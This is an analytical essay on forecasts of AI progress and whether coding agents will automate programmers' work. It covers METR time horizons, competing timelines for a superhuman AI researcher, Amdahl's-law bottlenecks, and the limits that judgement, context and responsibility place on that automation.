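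The definition of a week can matter as much. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers from early 2026, started from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and projected that AI would manage week-long tasks in 2028, month-long tasks a year later and year-long tasks by 2031. With a doubling time of seven months, those dates follow only if a week means 168 hours, including nights and weekends, but METR measures human time in working hours. With a 40-hour week, the same calculation puts week-long tasks in February 2027, and models reached that length slightly earlier.

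Other extrapolations have predicted faster progress than occurred. According to a comment in tdo's thread, the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model METR had measured by then, had an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised that estimate to 75%.

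The weakest step in the argument is the last, from doing long tasks to doing all of programmers' work. One reason to believe it, given in the explainer, is that people might be able to split even very complex problems into pieces that take a year or less. But Nguyen and Fithian found that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount, and METR's tests contain no year-long tasks that people have been timed on. METR also says on its results page that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Most jobs, it notes, involve other people and goals that no program can score, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

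The forecasters have lost some faith in the method. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They subtract one from this speed-up and assume that the remainder keeps doubling, so a speed-up of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5. Speed-ups bear more directly on automation, but they are much harder to measure than benchmark scores.

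Extrapolating the trend is most useful for predicting how agents will do on well-specified tasks with checkable results, where it has recently been more accurate than cautious forecasts. It can't predict when a whole job will be automated, because it doesn't cover the other work the job involves.

### Forecasts twenty years apart

The AI Futures Project expects much faster change than the table indicates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November that a *Superhuman AI Researcher* will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that before 2028, AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work. They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development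 by a substantial amount.

Three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that progress there is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. The table above keeps the doubling time fixed, but it should keep shrinking if AI speeds up AI research. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of this feedback leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

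Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in AI's skill at choosing what research to try | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that AI company staff report | mid-2028 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
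| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent, since most rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports about itself. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3-fold. The full model has also forecast speed-ups poorly. In August, even its fastest version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion, so it is hard to know how far to trust the model's forecast for 2027.

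The Forecasting Research Institute published far later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

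Part of the gap exists because the forecasts are about different milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs to be good at one kind of work inside one company, while the panels' milestone requires AI to succeed in every such occupation, so slow progress in a single occupation could delay it for years. The panels also answered in April and May, before METR's assessment. But the AI Futures Project's forecast about virtually all tasks is closer to the panels' milestone, and it requires AI to beat top experts, a higher standard than the 90th percentile. Different wording can't explain most of the two-decade gap between that forecast and the panels'. The groups disagree about how fast AI will improve, how far that improvement will spread beyond programming, or both.

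Neither group was asked when companies will stop employing programmers. A Superhuman AI Researcher would probably have to be an excellent programmer, so if AI Futures is right, AI could do most programming at a leading AI company by the end of 2027. Banks and hospitals might still take years to let AI program their own systems. Forecasts of slower growth don't necessarily put automation decades away, either. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the fast doubling will end in 2026 or 2027, but its median for AGI is still only about three years away.

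### How the slowest work limits the gain

A programmer's output depends on all the steps between an idea and working software, including the ones AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table applies it to three shares of a programmer's work, the lowest of which is the 11% of the week that Microsoft's developers spent coding.

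| Share of work sped up | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 16.8 | 20 |

If AI does 60% of the work ten times faster, a 40-hour job takes 18.4 hours, and 16 of them go to the work the AI doesn't do. Making the AI ten times faster again saves only about two more hours. If AI instead does 95% of the work ten times faster, the same job takes 5.8 hours. Once agents are fast, the length of a job depends mostly on which kinds of work they still can't do.

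This is a good reason to doubt that a large gain in coding produces an equally large gain in finished software. It is also a way to check claims such as Cotra's inference that researchers' labour at Anthropic has sped up tenfold, which is possible only if AI speeds up at least 90% of their work.

The formula assumes that the remaining work stays the same size, but it could grow or shrink. Agents can create more work for people, as in the companies where code reviews became longer. If the untouched work grew from 40% to 50% of the original total, the 2.17-fold speed-up in the table would fall to 1.79. But agents may learn to do some of the reviewing, and a smaller team needs fewer meetings. Raising the share of work that agents do from 60% to 95% lifts the upper limit on the speed-up from 2.5 to 20, so the last kinds of work that agents learn could add more to the speed-up than all the earlier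 ones.

A company can also do more of the work that AI speeds up. If agents write experiment code in minutes, researchers may test ten ideas where they used to pick one, and the formula doesn't count that gain because it assumes a fixed amount of work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from METR's assessment that no observed bottleneck or strong diminishing return would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This is evidence against a nearby limit, but Anthropic redacted much of the basis for METR's conclusions. An AI company also faces unusually few of the delays that slow software development elsewhere.

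Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) emphasise those outside delays in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider advanced AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI might find new drugs much faster but companies might still wait years for clinical trials. They don't treat such delays as permanent, and propose asking whether trials could be made faster and how regulators would have to change.

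An AI agent could write a hospital's new records system in a week, but the hospital would still need to move its old records, train its staff and check that the system is safe. Kapoor and colleagues make a good case that the effects of AI will lag behind its capability. Their essay doesn't estimate the lag, so a reader can't use it to judge whether the effects will arrive in 2028 or 2048.

Bottlenecks also don't guarantee that programmers will keep their jobs. Even if AI could do only 60% of the work, a company with a total speed-up of 2.17 would need only 46% of the programmer hours to produce the same amount of software. Whether it cut jobs would depend on the demand for software.

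### Judgement and unclear goals

Much of a programmer's work involves decisions that can't be checked against a correct answer, such as which problem to work on, whether a slower but simpler design is better, and when a product is good enough to release. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to become clear. If models improve mainly on work that is easy to check, they could complete longer and longer tasks of that kind and still be unable to run a project.

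Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that skills that are harder to check may not have improved as much. Progress had not accelerated in the same way on WeirdML V2, where models worked without external tools, but Epoch AI had too little early data to be sure.

METR has seen failures of judgement in strong models. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But it sometimes misread nuanced instructions. In a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

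METR (2026) later tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release in November. METR judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of how well it sped up the training of a small language model. METR still thought full automation of AI research and development was unlikely, but was uncertain.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks designed to test judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, which METR's researchers scored. The quality of these tests is hard to check automatically, because a test can run perfectly and still measure nothing of interest. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

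These results show that a model can finish a week of well-specified work and still be bad at deciding what work is worth doing. They are weaker evidence about ordinary programming, because few programmers design AI tests or grade philosophy. A better test of ordinary programming would be a harder version of the cases where agents miss unstated requirements in a codebase.

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their project CRUX tests agents on long, messy jobs, including open-ended AI research. In its first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. A rejected paper may contain competent code and experiments, so the rejections are evidence against agents doing a researcher's whole job, but little evidence of how much of it they can do.

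The gap is growing only if open-ended skills are improving more slowly than verifiable ones. There is little evidence of this because few measurements of open-ended work have been repeated. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. The two accounts may refer to different tasks or standards. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

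Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI not improving at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. He argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work but take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over. One of his examples is a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

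Todd expects that if existing trends continue for four more years, AI will be superhuman at many hard-to-verify tasks. If he is right about the lag, poor judgement will delay the automation of most of a programmer's job by a few years. METR's ratings of test design fit his view, but they cover one skill over one year. The benchmarks he relies on also need a way to score answers, so they may leave out the decisions that are hardest to judge. If AI lacks a skill today, that is therefore weak evidence that it will still lack it in 2030, but progress on scored philosophical arguments is also weak evidence that an agent will soon know what a customer needs.

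### Missing context and responsibility

Programmers know things that aren't in their instructions, such as why an earlier design failed or which customer depends on a strange feature. METR's tasks need little of this knowledge, and agents do worse on messier tasks. A long time horizon on these tasks therefore overstates what an agent can do when it starts work at an unfamiliar company.

Better tools and memory can supply some of this context. An agent can keep notes on its own decisions, and it can search and read far more old discussions and design documents than a new employee would. Context makes a large difference. On LongCLI-Bench, a short human-written plan more than tripled Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate. In companies that write things down, lack of context is therefore a weak argument for a permanent limit on what agents can do.

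The reply is weaker for knowledge that exists only in people's heads. In the LongCLI-Bench trial, a person had to understand the task well enough to write the plan. An agent could ask colleagues questions, but someone would have to take time to answer them and notice when the agent failed to ask. Memory can also preserve mistakes, and the agents that built on their own earlier code often did worse because of it.

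Responsibility is a separate problem, because software has to keep working after someone has written it. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, list the costs that an organisation takes on when it builds a tool instead of buying one. In simplified form, over T months:

total cost = writing + verifying + migrating + T × (hosting + maintenance) + expected cost of failure

Better agents clearly reduce the work of writing software. Malo and colleagues treat it as an open question whether agents also reduce the work of verifying it, maintaining it and dealing with failures. Suppose a tool takes 100 hours to write, 30 to verify and 20 to migrate to, then needs five hours of upkeep a month for two years, with another 20 hours set aside for failures. The total is 290 hours. If an agent cuts the writing to ten hours and changes nothing else, the total falls to 200 hours, a saving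 of 31%.

Checking software can require knowledge that its tests don't cover. Malo and colleagues cite a case in which a physicist supervising a coding agent found an invalid physical calculation, even though the program had passed its numerical tests. The supervisor in this case needed to understand physics more than programming. A company might therefore keep people to check software and still employ fewer programmers.

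There are early signs that organisations are building some software instead of buying it. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 2026, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build what it needed with coding agents. If this became common, programmers at companies that sell software could lose work, even if the buyers fired none. The survey doesn't show how much money was involved or whether the replacements were reliable, and bought software has meanwhile gained a larger share of US investment.

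The need for someone to take responsibility is a strong reason to think a company will keep some people who understand its software, but a much weaker reason to think it will keep more than a tenth of its present programmers. One person can sign off on the work of many agents, but only as much of it as that person can check. The number of programmers a company needs will therefore depend largely on how quickly people, with help from other agents, can establish that software is safe to use.
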